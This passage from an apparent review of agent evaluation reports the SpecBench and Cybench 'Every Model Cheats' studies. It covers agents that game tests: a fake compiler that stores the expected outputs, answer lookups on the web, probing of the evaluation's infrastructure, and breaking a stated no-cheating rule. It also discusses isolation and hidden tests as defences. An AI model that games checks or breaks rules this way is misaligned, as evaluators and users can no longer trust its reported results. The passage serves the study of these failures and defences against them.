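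Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, used hidden tests on much larger programs. Their 30 tasks range from a data-file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features that the instructions already require. The study measures the gap between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = \text{visible pass rate} - \text{hidden pass rate}$$

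Most agents got almost full marks on the visible tests, but the largest gaps grew with the length of the reference program. The 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Length explained only about a fifth of the variation, so it is at best a rough predictor of the gap.

In the most extreme case, the agent wrote a "compiler" that did not compile anything and instead stored the expected output for each visible test in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure kept the fake one because it scored higher on the visible tests.

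The gap is better evidence of how far visible tests overstate a program's quality than of how often agents cheat. Zhao and colleagues call it a measure of reward hacking, but that name is too broad because deliberate exploits were rare. Usually, a program's features worked separately but failed together, as in a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The researchers say this was not deliberate.

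Giving the agent additional tests that combined features reduced the database task's gap from 35 points to 9, but richer visible tests widened the compiler's gap by 25 points.

Hidden tests work well against memorised answers, but they cannot replace isolation, because a candidate that can change how the test program records results can fake passes on hidden tests too. A judge that reads the code might notice the tampering, but it could also miss it.

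### Instructions not to cheat

Telling the agent not to cheat requires no change to the harness. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions with 22 models on 23 tasks from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, the agent must break into a practice system or solve a puzzle to find a secret text called a flag. The tasks came from past contests whose solutions were online, and the agents had web access.

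Each model attempted every task once under each of three conditions. The first had no instruction about cheating. The second asked the agent to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the answer online or in the evaluation's files. The third listed the forbidden actions and warned that any of them would mean automatic failure. An AI judge and a pattern search examined each record, and a human resolved the remaining disagreements.

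| Result | No instruction | Request | Warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts that involved cheating | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes that involved cheating | 78 of 210 | 30 of 204 | 11 of 185 |
| Tasks solved without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Attempts that cheated through the web | 161 | 76 | 25 |
| Attempts that probed the evaluation's infrastructure | 15 | 29 | 20 |

The figures for the request cover 21 models, because one model's run under that condition was invalid. Some attempts cheated in both ways.

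Honest solutions became more common as cheating fell. When given no instruction, agents had evidently looked up answers to some tasks they could have solved themselves. Dan and colleagues saw the same thing on SWE-Bench Pro when they blocked GitHub.

The instructions worked much better against web searches than against attempts to find the answer in files or settings on the machine. Seven models that had not probed the infrastructure without an instruction did so under the warning. The proportions shifted partly because the models that searched the web most had stopped doing so. The rise from 15 to 20 attempts is also small enough to be chance, so the evidence that the warning failed to reduce probing is stronger than the evidence that it increased probing.

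Models responded very differently. Claude Opus 4.8 went from cheating in 65.2% of attempts to none, while Qwen3 Coder Next stayed at 17.4% under all three conditions. Eight models had at least one pass that involved cheating despite the warning. In seven attempts, the agent mentioned the rule and then broke it.

With one attempt per task, small differences for a single model mean little. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model could differ by about four of the 23 tasks by chance. In a shorter post with the same title, Kouremetis (2026) says the instructions backfired on four models. In the full paper, Kouremetis and colleagues more cautiously report that such increases were indistinguishable from noise.

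The overall effect was larger than in METR's test of o3 and closer to what BlueDot found when it threatened o3 with disqualification. The warning in the Cybench study combined a threat with a list of forbidden actions, so the study cannot show which part caused the effect.

Isolation works even if the model ignores its instructions, and Hu and colleagues' experiments showed that training can make a model less likely to follow them. Blocking the solution sites would have stopped much of the web cheating that persisted despite the warning, and keeping the answers off the agent's machine would have made probing useless.

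Kouremetis and colleagues recommend using both, and there is little reason not to. A written rule takes almost no effort to add, and it makes the records easier to judge, because an agent that breaks it can't have mistaken the shortcut for an allowed method.
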